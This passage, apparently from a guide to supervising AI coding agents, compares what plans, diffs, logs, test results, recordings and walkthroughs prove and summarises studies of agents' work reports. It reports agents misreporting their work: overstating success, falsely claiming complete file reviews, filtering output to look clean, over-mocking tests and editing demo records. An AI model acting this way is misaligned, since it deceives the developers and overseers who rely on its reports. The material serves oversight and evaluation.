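Queues reduce it too, because agents don't stop at regular intervals. In a standard queueing model, the agents' working time and the developer's checking time vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 30 and 6 minutes. With six agents, the developer then has nothing to check 19% of the time, because all six are working, and completes about 8 checks an hour instead of 10. Each agent is checked every 44.5 minutes on average instead of every 36, because it waits an average of 8.5 minutes for the developer. Six agents therefore get slightly less done than five would if they never had to wait.

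Hurrying the checks can reduce the number of agents a developer can supervise if it leads to missed errors. With each check halved to 3 minutes and switching time ignored, the formula gives (30 + 3) / 3 = 11 agents. But if one hurried check in four misses an error that later takes the developer 15 minutes to sort out, the average time per check rises to 3 + 15 / 4 = 6.75 minutes, and the estimate drops to 5.4 agents, lower than with careful checks. The agent may also have spent the half-hour after the missed error building on it.

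The same arithmetic shows why frequent prompts reduce fan-out so much. An agent that works for 5 minutes and then asks a question that takes 1 minute to answer has a fan-out of (5 + 1) / 1 = 6, as before. Adding the 3 minutes of switching time lowers it to (5 + 4) / 4 = 2.25, whereas the longer check every half-hour still allowed four agents. Switching takes the same time whether the question is large or trivial, so a developer with several agents gains more from fewer interruptions than from shorter ones.

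The number of agents a developer can manage depends heavily on the kind of work. A vague request might need attention after 2 minutes, while a large but well-tested conversion from one programming language to another might run all night. The times in these examples do not come from measurements of coding agents.

### What developers do in practice

SWE-chat gives the most detailed public view of how people supervise agents. Its sessions come from more than 700 public repositories whose developers installed a tool from the company Entire. The tool saves each session's log, links it to the resulting commit, and records which lines the agent wrote and which the person wrote. Baumann and colleagues used language models to label the users' messages, after comparing several models with human experts on a sample.

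In the sessions, people stayed closely involved in the work. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn, from the user's message to the agent's reply, lasted about 20 seconds. Nine in ten turns took less than 90 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. If a developer needs one minute to check the result of a 20-second turn, the fan-out estimate is 1.3 agents, so the developer has no time to supervise a second one.

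Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In one case, a user asked it to update a README, the file that introduces a project, and it began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. After about 46% of turns, users waited for the agent to finish and then corrected its approach, rejected the work or reported that it was broken. Together, interruptions and these objections followed half of all user messages.

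In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues compared this with Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, also from 2026, which reported broadly similar turn lengths but many more such questions. The difference may be partly due to the users, since SWE-chat includes only people who chose to publish their logs. Either way, a developer cannot assume that an agent will ask when a request is ambiguous, and in SWE-chat users noticed most of the misunderstandings themselves.

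Claude Code makes a particular tool call when it finishes a plan and is ready to carry it out. That call makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Many users evidently read enough of the plan to see that they wanted something else, and stopped the agent before it changed any code. This is some of the best evidence that people use a checkpoint when it comes at a convenient moment and gives them something worth reading.

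Users seem to catch problems they can see. They objected most often, 74% of the time, in two groups of tasks, one of which was work on the visible parts of websites and apps. Security faults are harder to notice. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the 41% of sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and 0.15 in sessions where the person and the agent both wrote code. Users objected about equally often in both kinds of session. The tasks may have differed, so this does not prove that writing some of the code oneself prevents security faults, but it suggests that frequent corrections do not guarantee safe code.

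The dataset also lacks companies' private code, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository. If a user gave up and threw away all of the agent's work, the log usually never reached the dataset, so the worst sessions are probably missing. More importantly for background agents, a person who replies every 20 seconds is in a different position from one who returns after an hour. The figures measure how often agents need correction when someone is there, not how many of those corrections a developer would still make after an hour away, with five other results waiting.

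### Empty approvals and better-placed checks

Thoughtworks' *Human-in-the-loop theater* defines its title term as keeping a person in the process as an "empty approval step rather than a real check". This is the likely result when a developer has too many agents and too little time. The person still clicks the button and the approval is still recorded, so a manager may believe that somebody examined the work.

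The consultancy considers running several agent sessions in parallel under fairly direct control a sensible way to start, and its own staff mostly work this way. But it warns that attention and reviewing capacity become bottlenecks, and that when several developers each run multiple agents, changes can arrive faster than the team can test and release them. It advises teams to work out how much they can review and deliver before they add sessions. In the fan-out estimate, this means including the final review in the time per check. Many developers probably leave it out when they decide to start another agent.

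A different response is to move people away from individual steps. The website Infrastructure as Code, where a Thoughtworks engineer writes about automated systems, distinguishes humans "in the loop", who inspect every line, from humans "on the loop", who build the tests and other checks that every change must pass. The engineer draws on an earlier change in the industry, when teams went from repairing each release by hand to improving the process that produced the releases, so that later ones would be safer too. The engineer answers the objection that language models are too unreliable for this by arguing that human programmers are also unpredictable, and that teams have always managed them with a mix of strict checks and judgement.

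Unlike a tired reviewer, an automatic check is as thorough on the hundredth change as on the first. Cursor supports hooks, which are scripts that a team writes to run before a command or after an edit. Ana's team could use one to reject any edit to the payment code. In Cursor's cloud, however, hooks do not run during the first exploratory turns, before the agent has an environment it can write to.

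But a team can only automate the checks it has thought of, and no test covered the theatre's text messages. If the colleague who asked about them had spent the morning approving commands to list files, they might well have skimmed the pull request.

The strongest arrangement for Ana's team therefore combines the two approaches. The sandbox, the tests and a classifier can handle routine commands. A person reads the plan, because omissions are easiest to correct at that stage, and decides whether to allow any step that Git cannot undo, such as an email to customers. Someone also reviews the finished change before it is merged.

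Even when an approval step is well placed, reviewers can start approving plans out of habit, so the team could track how often they reject one. If 500 plans in a row pass without a comment, either the agent made no mistakes or people have stopped reading. The team could insert a deliberately faulty plan among the real ones to help determine which.

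## What do plans, logs, screenshots and recordings prove?

When Ana reviews the finished fix for the start times, she may find a plan, a test log, two screenshots and a short video next to the diff. How much each one proves depends mainly on who or what made it. The agent's environment captures records, such as the session log, as events happen, while the model writes accounts, such as a plan or a work report.

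Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) make the same distinction in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. A session leaves a plan, a log of tool calls and a closing report. The agent writes the plan and the report but not the log, so a reader can check them against the log.

An agent's account of its work can be entirely false, while a record is usually accurate but may not show what the developer wants to check. It may show yesterday's version of the website, for example. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore require evidence to concern the same object, conditions and software state as the claim it supports. They studied real sessions in which an agent conceded, after the user objected, that part of its report was wrong or unsupported. Often the agent had done real work and run checks, but the checks didn't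 establish what it claimed.

Much of what a developer sees is partly a record of what happened and partly the agent's account of it. A browser produces the image in a screenshot, but the agent chooses the page, the data on it and when to capture it. The agent's description of a test doesn't affect whether the test passes, but the agent may have written the test.

### Why the makers offer artifacts

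In a section of its Antigravity launch announcement headed "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", Google argued that screenshots and walkthroughs give developers the "necessary and sufficient context" to validate an agent's work. Hou (2025), in *Defying Gravity*, compared artifacts with the slides of his talk, which were easier to follow than a long stream of words. He also explained that the model decides whether a task needs an artifact (changing a title probably doesn't) and which kind to make.

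Cursor's chief executive, Truell, makes a similar case in *The third era of AI software development*. He writes that cloud agents return with "logs, video recordings, and live previews rather than diffs", and he thinks these let one person evaluate several agents without reconstructing each session. His colleague Jonas Nelle was more cautious in Latent Space's March 2026 podcast *Cursor's Third Era*. Nelle watches the video first because it is much easier to start with than a giant diff, but he called it "not a substitute for reviewing code".

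Nelle also uses videos to compare different models' attempts at the same task. He can watch four 20-second videos instead of reading four 700-line diffs. This quickly eliminates bad attempts, but it ranks the rest by what appears on the screen, so a version that has an attractive page but handles passwords carelessly could come first.

These arguments are mostly about saving reading time. Developers do need that, but it is less clear that easier reading helps them find more mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that does errands in a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza and two side dishes. According to the agent's written trace, the cart held three items. The participant believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two.

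The researchers later built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small and did not involve programming, but a developer who relies on a neat summary could easily have the same problem.

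### Task lists and plans

Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes a task list and an implementation plan that the model writes before it writes any code. The task list can show how the agent has divided up the job, and a tick next to an item means the model has marked it as finished. Ana's agent could truthfully list "find other places that display the time" and tick it after one search for the word "email", which would miss the text messages.

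An implementation plan contains more technical detail, such as which files the agent intends to change. It is evidence of what the agent intended to do, but not of what it did. A developer who remembers approving a sensible plan may still read the result less critically.

An agent's task list and its prose plan can differ a good deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared them in 535 sessions that had both. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the average score was 0.275. They explain that an agent usually writes the list early and follows the wording of the request, whereas it often writes the prose plan after reading some code and covers only the next few steps. A reviewer who wants to know whether the agent did what it set out to do may therefore need both.

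### Diffs

Git produces a diff by comparing two versions of the files, so the agent that writes the new lines doesn't choose which of them the diff shows. The diff is the most dependable record of what will enter the shared code, although Google notes in its Antigravity tutorial that a diff is "technically not an artifact".

A diff does not establish that the new lines work, or even that they run. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page and search again to see all the serious findings. The diff was accurate, but the page still requested 100 results every time, so the new default never applied. The line that made this request was in code the agent had not changed, and a diff usually shows only a few unchanged lines around each edit.

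For the same reason, Ana's first diff could not show the faulty copy in the text-message program. To find omissions like this, a reviewer has to look beyond the diff or know the software well.

### Logs and Codex's citations

A full session log shows much that a diff can't, such as whether the tests ran and in what order things happened. To make these long logs easier to use, OpenAI trained Codex to link its statements to the files it changed and the commands it ran. OpenAI also penalised the model in training when its results were inconsistent with its actions, because early versions often claimed to have finished impossible tasks.

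Under the standing instructions that OpenAI published at the launch, a citation to code gives the file and line numbers. A citation to command output identifies the saved output and the lines within it, which must be directly relevant to the words just before the citation. When Codex summarises a pull request, it should cite files for the changes and command output for the tests.

Suppose Ana's agent writes "All email tests pass" and cites a log line that reads "12 passed". She can follow the link and confirm that a test command printed that line. This is much better evidence than the sentence alone, because it would be hard for the agent to cite the output of tests that never ran. But the agent chose which line to cite, so Ana has to read the surrounding log to find out whether the agent edited the code again after that run, or whether the tests for refunds failed two commands later.

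The instructions also tell Codex to leave the citations out of the pull request's description, so a colleague who reads only the pull request would see the statement about the tests without the link.

Command output can mislead even when the agent quotes it correctly. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for formatting errors and common mistakes. The agent's command kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported that everything was clean, but Biome can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later run found one.

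A log can also describe the wrong version of the software. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live website was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but its output listed an older commit because the new program had not started and the old one was still running. Anyone could have caught the error by comparing that commit identifier with the fix's, which makes the identifier one of the most useful details in a deployment log.

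Finally, the person who needs the log may not have access to it. Team members who are not administrators can use the diagnostics tool built into Cursor's cloud agents to fetch only the transcripts of their own runs. Ana's colleague might have the agent's video in the pull request but be unable to open the log through that tool.

### Test results

A test result records whether a particular test passed or failed on a particular version of the code. If continuous integration produced the result, it came from a machine the agent does not control. But the tests usually come from the agent's branch, so the agent may have written or changed them.

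An agent that misunderstands the request can repeat its mistake in the test, as Ana could have done with the voucher bug. It can also make a test easier to pass by replacing part of the system with a mock, a simple stand-in that returns prepared answers. A test for the theatre's emails might mock the email service so that no real customer receives a message. That is good practice, but the test then passes even if the real service would reject the email.

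*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks. It warns that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but less effective at checking how the real parts work together. Yang and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in a plug-in for OpenCode, a coding agent. The plug-in passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds with a mock in place of OpenCode's services, and the agent told the user that the plug-in should start normally. When the user tried it, the program hung.

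One easy precaution is to run a new test on the old code first. Willison writes in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (2026) that he often starts sessions by asking for "red/green TDD", in which the agent writes a test, watches it fail and then writes the code that makes it pass. Ana's agent did roughly this when it reproduced the wrong time with the date set to 20 October. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code does detect the fault, but it might miss similar faults elsewhere.

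### Screenshots and recordings

A screenshot can show how a page looked at one moment, which is often enough to review a changed colour or a misplaced button. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour. Suppose Ana's agent books a seat on 12 November for a performance on 24 November and takes a screenshot of the email, which gives the correct time of 7:30 pm. The old code would have produced the same email, because the clocks do not change between those two dates.

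A recording adds the sequence of clicks, so it can show that a form opens, accepts an entry and displays a result, but it follows only one path through the software. AI Engineer's *Defying Gravity*, a written version of Hou's talk, raises this objection to his demonstration, calling the recording evidence of the interactions it contains "rather than a guarantee that every application behavior is correct."

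A recording of one path can easily miss a fault. Suppose every customer books exactly three weeks ahead. The old code gives the wrong time only if the clocks change between the booking and the performance. The clocks change twice a year, so this affects bookings made on 42 days, or 11.5% of the year. A recording of one booking on a random day would miss the fault 88.5% of the time, and 20 bookings on random days would all miss it about 9% of the time (0.885²⁰ ≈ 0.09). If a fault affects only one booking in a thousand, 20 random bookings would all miss it 98% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 to reduce that to 5%.

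Agents choose their paths deliberately, and a well-chosen path can be far better than a random one. But an agent may film only the cases it had in mind when it wrote the code. Nelle and Robbins, in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, describe an agent that added a label counting the errors in a file. The agent sensibly tested the label on a file with several errors and on a file with none, but neither test would reveal whether the label reads "Found 1 errors" when a file has exactly one.

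Cursor has a better method for bug fixes. A developer can add the command `/repro` to a request, and the agent records the bug, fixes it and records the same steps again. Nelle demonstrated this on Latent Space with a bug in Cursor itself. If a user attached several images to a request and then removed some, the agent still received all of them. In the first video the agent received five images, and in the second it received only the remaining one. He said that fixes like this used to take a long time to confirm, and that he can now merge one in about 90 seconds.

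The first video, which shows the wrong time, makes the second, which shows the right time, much more informative. If Ana's agent had been required to record the first before the second, it could not have used the booking for 24 November. The two videos still prove only that this sequence of steps now works, and 90 seconds is too short to find out what else a large change has affected.

The filmed environment can also differ from the one customers use. In Willison's *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (2026), an agent wrote a script for a video demonstration and created a database for it. The script also replaced the browser's clipboard with a stand-in. When the agent clicked a copy button, the word "Copied" appeared. Willison published the script, so anyone can find the substitution, but someone who saw only the video could not tell whether the button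 works with a real clipboard.

Mastra, which makes software for building agents, offers a tool that lets an agent start and stop a recording and caption the main actions. Viewers see the captions together with the recorded images, but a caption such as "Discount applied correctly" is the agent's account of what happened.

A recording may also be incomplete. In another demonstration on Latent Space, the agent pasted 5,000 letters into a field to trigger an error message. The video ended before the message appeared, but a screenshot showed it.

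### Walkthroughs and other selected evidence

The closing walkthrough is the agent's summary of the finished work. In Antigravity, it is one form of the work report. A sample from Google lists the completed features, the technology used, the results of the agent's checks, and instructions for running the software. Hou said the walkthrough is meant to prove to the human that the agent "did the correct thing" and "did it well".

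It cannot prove that by itself, because the agent writes it. Its main use is to show the reviewer what to check. If the agent mentions changing the expected time in the July test, Ana knows to look at the theatre's programme. But the agent could leave out that change without writing anything false.

Walkthroughs and other closing reports leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. When they gave a language model only the reports and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Low coverage is not a fault in itself, since a summary doesn't need to mention every file search. But coverage was about the same in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so a reader could not use it to identify the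 troubled sessions.

The study also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Someone who approved the plan is particularly at risk of being misled, because a report that matches it will look right.

Even a small gap between an agent's claim and its evidence can matter. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request had not changed, because the agent had pushed to a branch in the main repository while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork.

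Willison built Showboat to make demonstrations harder to fake. The agent gives the tool a command, and Showboat runs it and adds the command and its output to a document. The agent can also add comments. Most of the evidence is therefore a record of what ran, but the agent still chooses what to include. It can also remove the latest entry if something has gone wrong, so it could delete a failed command and keep the next, successful one. Willison has also caught agents editing the document directly, which can leave output in it that no command produced.

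Showboat can also rerun all the commands in a document and report any differences, though Willison is not entirely convinced by the feature's design. If Ana ran it on a clean machine, she could get the output without depending on the agent, although the agent would still have chosen the commands.

### Cursor's plug-in links

One task at Cursor shows how these kinds of evidence fit together. Cursor runs a marketplace for plug-ins, which can contain several kinds of component, such as skills, commands and hooks. Nelle and Robbins describe how a developer asked a cloud agent to link each component to its source code on GitHub. The developer specified which file each kind of component should link to and told the agent to test the result on a plug-in from the company Prisma.

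The agent wrote the feature and then recorded itself opening the Prisma plug-in's page and clicking each component to check its link. To reach the page on its own machine, it bypassed a feature flag, a switch that hides unfinished features from users, and restored the flag before pushing the code.

The agent also rebased its work, moving its changes onto the latest version of the shared code. It resolved the conflicts and combined everything into one commit. Nelle and Robbins do not say whether this happened before or after the filming. If it happened afterwards, the rest of the website had changed since the recording too.

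The video therefore showed slightly different software from what the agent delivered. The difference was probably harmless, and human developers bypass flags for the same reason. But the video alone could not show that the agent had restored the flag, or that the page still worked afterwards. The table lists what a reviewer could learn from each artifact. Nelle and Robbins describe the video, the restored flag and the single commit. The other rows cover material that a run like this normally produces or could produce.

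| Artifact | What it would establish | What would remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Task list and plan | How the agent meant to find the right file for each kind of component | Whether it did so |
| Recording | The links for the Prisma plug-in's components opened in the filmed version | Other plug-ins, kinds of component that Prisma's lacks, and the page with the flag restored |
| Screenshot | The icon appeared in the right place | Where the link leads |
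| Final diff | Which lines the agent delivered, and that the bypass is not among them | Whether those lines work |
| Session log, or citations to it | When the agent bypassed and restored the flag, rebased and filmed | Whether its tests were sufficient |
| Test results for the final commit | The tested behaviour works in the delivered version | Anything without a test, possibly including the links |
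| Closing walkthrough | What the agent reports having done, including the bypass if it mentions it | Everything in it, until someone compares it with the diff and the log |

The recording shows the links working, and the diff shows that the flag is back in place, but neither shows that the links work with the flag in place. To find out, someone would have to run the final commit and turn the feature on through the ordinary switch, without editing the code. Cursor's remote desktop makes this fairly easy, and an automated test could do it after every push.

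This last check would be much more important if the agent had bypassed a login page instead of a feature flag, because a page can work for an agent that skipped the login and fail for every customer who logs in.

### Checks that do not depend on the agent

All the evidence discussed so far depends partly on the agent's choices. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance what the software must do and using a check that the agent cannot influence.

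The simplest way is to keep some tests where the agent can neither read nor edit them, so that it can't fit its code to them or change the expected results. Ana's team could store them in a separate repository and have continuous integration run them on every pull request. One test might book tickets on both sides of a clock change and compare the times in the emails and text messages with the theatre's programme.

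If the service that runs the hidden tests sends back full error messages and allows ten attempts, the agent can gradually fit its code to the tests without seeing them. Returning only a pass or a fail is safer, but it makes honest mistakes harder to fix. The tests should also use the website from outside, as a customer's browser does, because code that runs in the same program as a test can interfere with the result. Someone still has to write these tests, and they cover only the cases that person thought of.

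When a trustworthy program already does the same job as the agent's code, the team can run both on a very large number of inputs and compare the results, which programmers call differential testing. For the theatre, a script could convert every half-hour over ten years to London time with both the agent's code and an independent time-zone program, and report any difference. It could do this once with the computer's date set to January and once with it set to July. A computer can finish these comparisons, about 350,000 in total, quickly, and the old code would have failed many of them.

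Yang and colleagues note that researchers have used differential testing to investigate incorrect patches that a benchmark's own tests had counted as correct. Carlini used a related method on the compiler that his 16 agents wrote. He built most of Linux with an established compiler and the remaining files with the new one, which helped locate the files that the new compiler miscompiled.

A comparison is unreliable if the reference program is wrong. If both programs use the same faulty time zone table, they will produce the same wrong answer and the comparison will miss the error. If Ana compared the corrected email program with the old one, the comparison would report the fix as an error. The method works better for rewrites and conversions, where the new program should behave exactly like the old one, than for new features, which have no reference.

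A machine-checked proof goes further because it can cover every possible input. The team writes a precise statement, such as "for any booking date and any performance, the email shows the performance's start time in London time." The agent then writes a proof in a language such as Lean. Nobody needs to trust the agent or read the proof, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow, as it did for Anthropic's team of a thousand agents.

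The agent must not be able to change the statement being proved, or it could prove something easier, such as that the email always displays some time of day. The checker must also report any assumptions the agent added without proof. A further difficulty with ordinary software is that the proof must be about the code that actually runs, not a simplified model of it. Few websites have a precise statement of what they should do, and writing one may take longer than writing the website.

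All three methods are also limited by the specification, which may be wrong. Suppose Ana's team proves that every email shows the start time in London time, and the theatre then takes a play to Paris for a week. The performances there start at 7:30 pm, which is 6:30 pm in London. The emails show 6:30 pm, as the proof guarantees, so the customers arrive an hour early.

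## How often are agents' reports of their own work wrong?

Few teams have hidden tests, a reference program or a proof for every task, so many developers use the work report to decide what to check and what to accept. A claim in the report is unfaithful if the session log contradicts it or does not support it. If Ana's agent writes "all tests pass" without having run them, the claim is unfaithful even if the tests would have passed.

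In everyday programming sessions from early 2026, somewhat more than a third of agents' reports of their own work contained at least one unfaithful claim. The rate was higher in tests with long, tedious tasks, and lower where researchers counted only false claims of completion.

### Training an agent to admit failure

Before launching Codex in May 2025, OpenAI found that early versions often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. It listed these false claims as one of four risks specific to the product, along with malicious use, prompt injection and ordinary coding mistakes.

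To train the model out of the habit, OpenAI altered real programming environments and generated artificial ones to create tasks for which the right answer was "I could not do this." In some, a file that the task required was missing. In others, the container held the wrong repository, as if Ana had asked for a change to the confirmation email and the agent had found only the theatre's payroll program.

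OpenAI used these environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a grader rewards the better ones. The grader penalised results that did not match the model's actions and rewarded the model for correctly acknowledging missing files, limits of the environment or its own uncertainty.

After the training, the agent correctly stated that it couldn't complete the task in 85% of artificial cases of this kind, up from 15% before. It still failed to say so in about one case in seven, even though it had trained for this sort of problem. A missing file is also fairly easy to notice, and the score gives little information about tasks that an agent could finish but finishes only in part.

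### Reports from real sessions

Yang and colleagues made the most careful count of false claims in agents' reports of ordinary work. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of session logs, and took one complete report from each where they could. They excluded texts that were not work reports or that they couldn't classify, which left 435 reports. One researcher checked each report against the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result.

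At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Given the sample size, chance could move this figure to anywhere between about 33% and 42%. The rules were fairly lenient, since a claim did not count as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't tested it, and claims that could not be settled from the records were left out of the count. Some unfaithful claims did little harm. For example, one agent reported a wrong count, but its comparison of two folders was still usable.

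The false claims were concentrated in some of the reports. Of the 162 reports with at least one false claim, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The study's published rates imply that about one in five of the claims it checked was unfaithful. If those claims had been spread randomly across the reports, they would have appeared in well over half of them. A reviewer who finds one false claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of that report.

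The sample is narrow. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an early release of the same collection, whose sessions date from January to April 2026. Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses for which the model was known. The 37% therefore mostly reflects Anthropic's models of early 2026, well before Claude Fable 5.2, and provides little evidence about Codex or Gemini. The data also comes from public repositories whose developers agreed to share their logs.

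Most of these sessions were interactive, with a person replying every few minutes or seconds. A background agent's report covers more work and usually makes more claims, any of which could be wrong. But an agent that works for an hour may run tests that an interactive agent leaves to the user. It isn't possible to tell from this sample which effect is larger.

### What the false claims are about

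To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims into four categories. Agents had conceded that these claims were wrong after users objected. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still worked the old way |
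| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence, although its checks had not isolated that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed |

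Overstated success is the most common kind of false claim, probably in part because users notice it. They complain immediately when a button doesn't work, but may never complain about a wrong explanation of an old bug. The 69.3% figure covers false claims that people caught and agents admitted, so it may not hold for the 162 faulty reports in the random sample.

Within this category, 110 claims concerned incomplete work. In another 71, the agent said the code would handle a condition that it did not handle. In one database task, two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but the code skipped any table that already had a certain kind of key and never restored that table's missing indexes. In the remaining 56, the agent treated an intermediate result, such as a passing test or a finished edit, as proof that a feature worked.

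Agents often make such claims after doing substantial work. One agent passed 225 tests but then pushed its work to the wrong place. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried a branch with the expected name, which changed nothing. It then pushed the work to the contributor's separate copy of the repository and confirmed that the pull request pointed there. Yang and colleagues classify this as overstated success because the agent had done the work but not delivered it.

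The agent that reported a website as "deployed and healthy" relied on a health check of the old version, which is misattributed evidence. The fixes were another push to the pull request and a new health check of the website after the new version had started. More tests of the code would not have revealed either mistake.

Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the pauses while users read and typed. Half of cases took less than six minutes, but one in ten took more than 32. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a random sample of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction must have been about the broken software rather than the agent's false claim.

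### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118.

Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In more than a quarter of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it visibly had not.

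Tang and colleagues' 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, which is a share of reports. Tang and colleagues couldn't count cases where a developer fixed the code without complaining or believed a false report.

Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. This does not show that agents' reports became less accurate, because the overall rate of complaints per user message fell over the same period. The rise was also not statistically significant among code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Part of it may have come from command-line sessions, which had more misreporting and made up more of the later data. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may also have contributed by rewarding correct code more than honest reports, so that agents improved faster at coding than at reporting.

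Agents rarely corrected themselves. They fixed the problem unprompted in 3% of the episodes, of all kinds, that developers and agents visibly resolved. In 91%, the developer had to object first, and nobody is there to do that while a background agent works.

### Long tasks that an agent could finish

Complaints and random samples both depend on the tasks developers happened to choose. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead tested twelve models on the same five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files fitted into every model's context window. The request put no pressure on the agent to cheat and asked it to explain the scope of its review.

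A program then checked the log to determine which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the log contained even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything; in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in only 19.6% did it admit it. Altogether, 622 reports, or 55% of all runs, were misleading about how much the agent had read.

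The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether this mattered. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but readers of their reports would have known that the review was incomplete.

Every model misled in most of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Within a company, more capable models were no more candid. In a further experiment, agents that had to use subagents completed more of their reviews, but when a review remained incomplete, they still failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

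OpenAI's earlier success with Codex seems to have carried over poorly to this situation. The three GPT-5.6 models, released more than a year after that training, gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. An agent that stops reading after 40 of 60 files doesn't run into an obvious obstacle, as it would if a required file were missing.

These rates come from tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding, with many files and clues spread across them, because smaller collections of files did not reliably produce false claims. The results are most relevant when a developer asks for something exhaustive, such as "check every place where we send a time to a customer," and should not be applied to ordinary bug fixes.

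### False claims of completion

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building or improving other agents, such as one that translates scientific documents. Of 61 final reports compared with the records, nine (about 15%) claimed that work was complete when the records showed it wasn't. Six came from 42 attempts to build an agent from scratch, and three from 19 attempts to improve an existing one. This rate is well below the 37% in Yang and colleagues' study, but it leaves out many of the smaller errors and unsupported explanations that they counted.

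All nine false reports claimed success, and no report that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. A developer short of time can therefore put more trust in admissions of failure and check the claims of success.

An accurate report can also mislead. Eleven of the agents built from nothing scored at least 90 out of 100 at the end of development on the example tasks their builders could see, but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. A builder that truthfully reported the first score would have told its customer almost nothing about the agent's real quality. In 13 of the 33 cases where a builder delivered an extended version of an existing agent, the delivered agent also misreported its own work, claiming outcomes that its records contradicted.

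Products may differ too, but the available comparison is small. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and agent software in six scenarios, three times each. A program compared the final messages with the command logs to find agents that claimed tests had passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations never did.

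Eighteen runs are too few to rank the products. If Gemini CLI and Claude Code were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance roughly 40% of the time. A product with no such faults in 18 runs could still have a true fault rate of up to about 15%.

The contrast was sharper when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Over six such replies, Codex always went along without mentioning the contradiction, and Claude Code never did. The surrounding software also mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to mention the contradiction half of the time in Gemini CLI but every time in OpenCode, so a result for a model may not apply to every product that uses it.

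### What the makers measure

Anthropic's system card of June 2026, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, includes a test of honesty about coding work. The model has to summarise a session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

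Yet in Smyth and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 explicitly claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs. The results probably differ because a failed test leaves an error message in the model's input, while an unopened file leaves nothing, so the model has to compare what it did with what the user asked for to report the gap. A low rate of false summaries in Anthropic's test therefore does not guarantee that an agent will notice what it left out.

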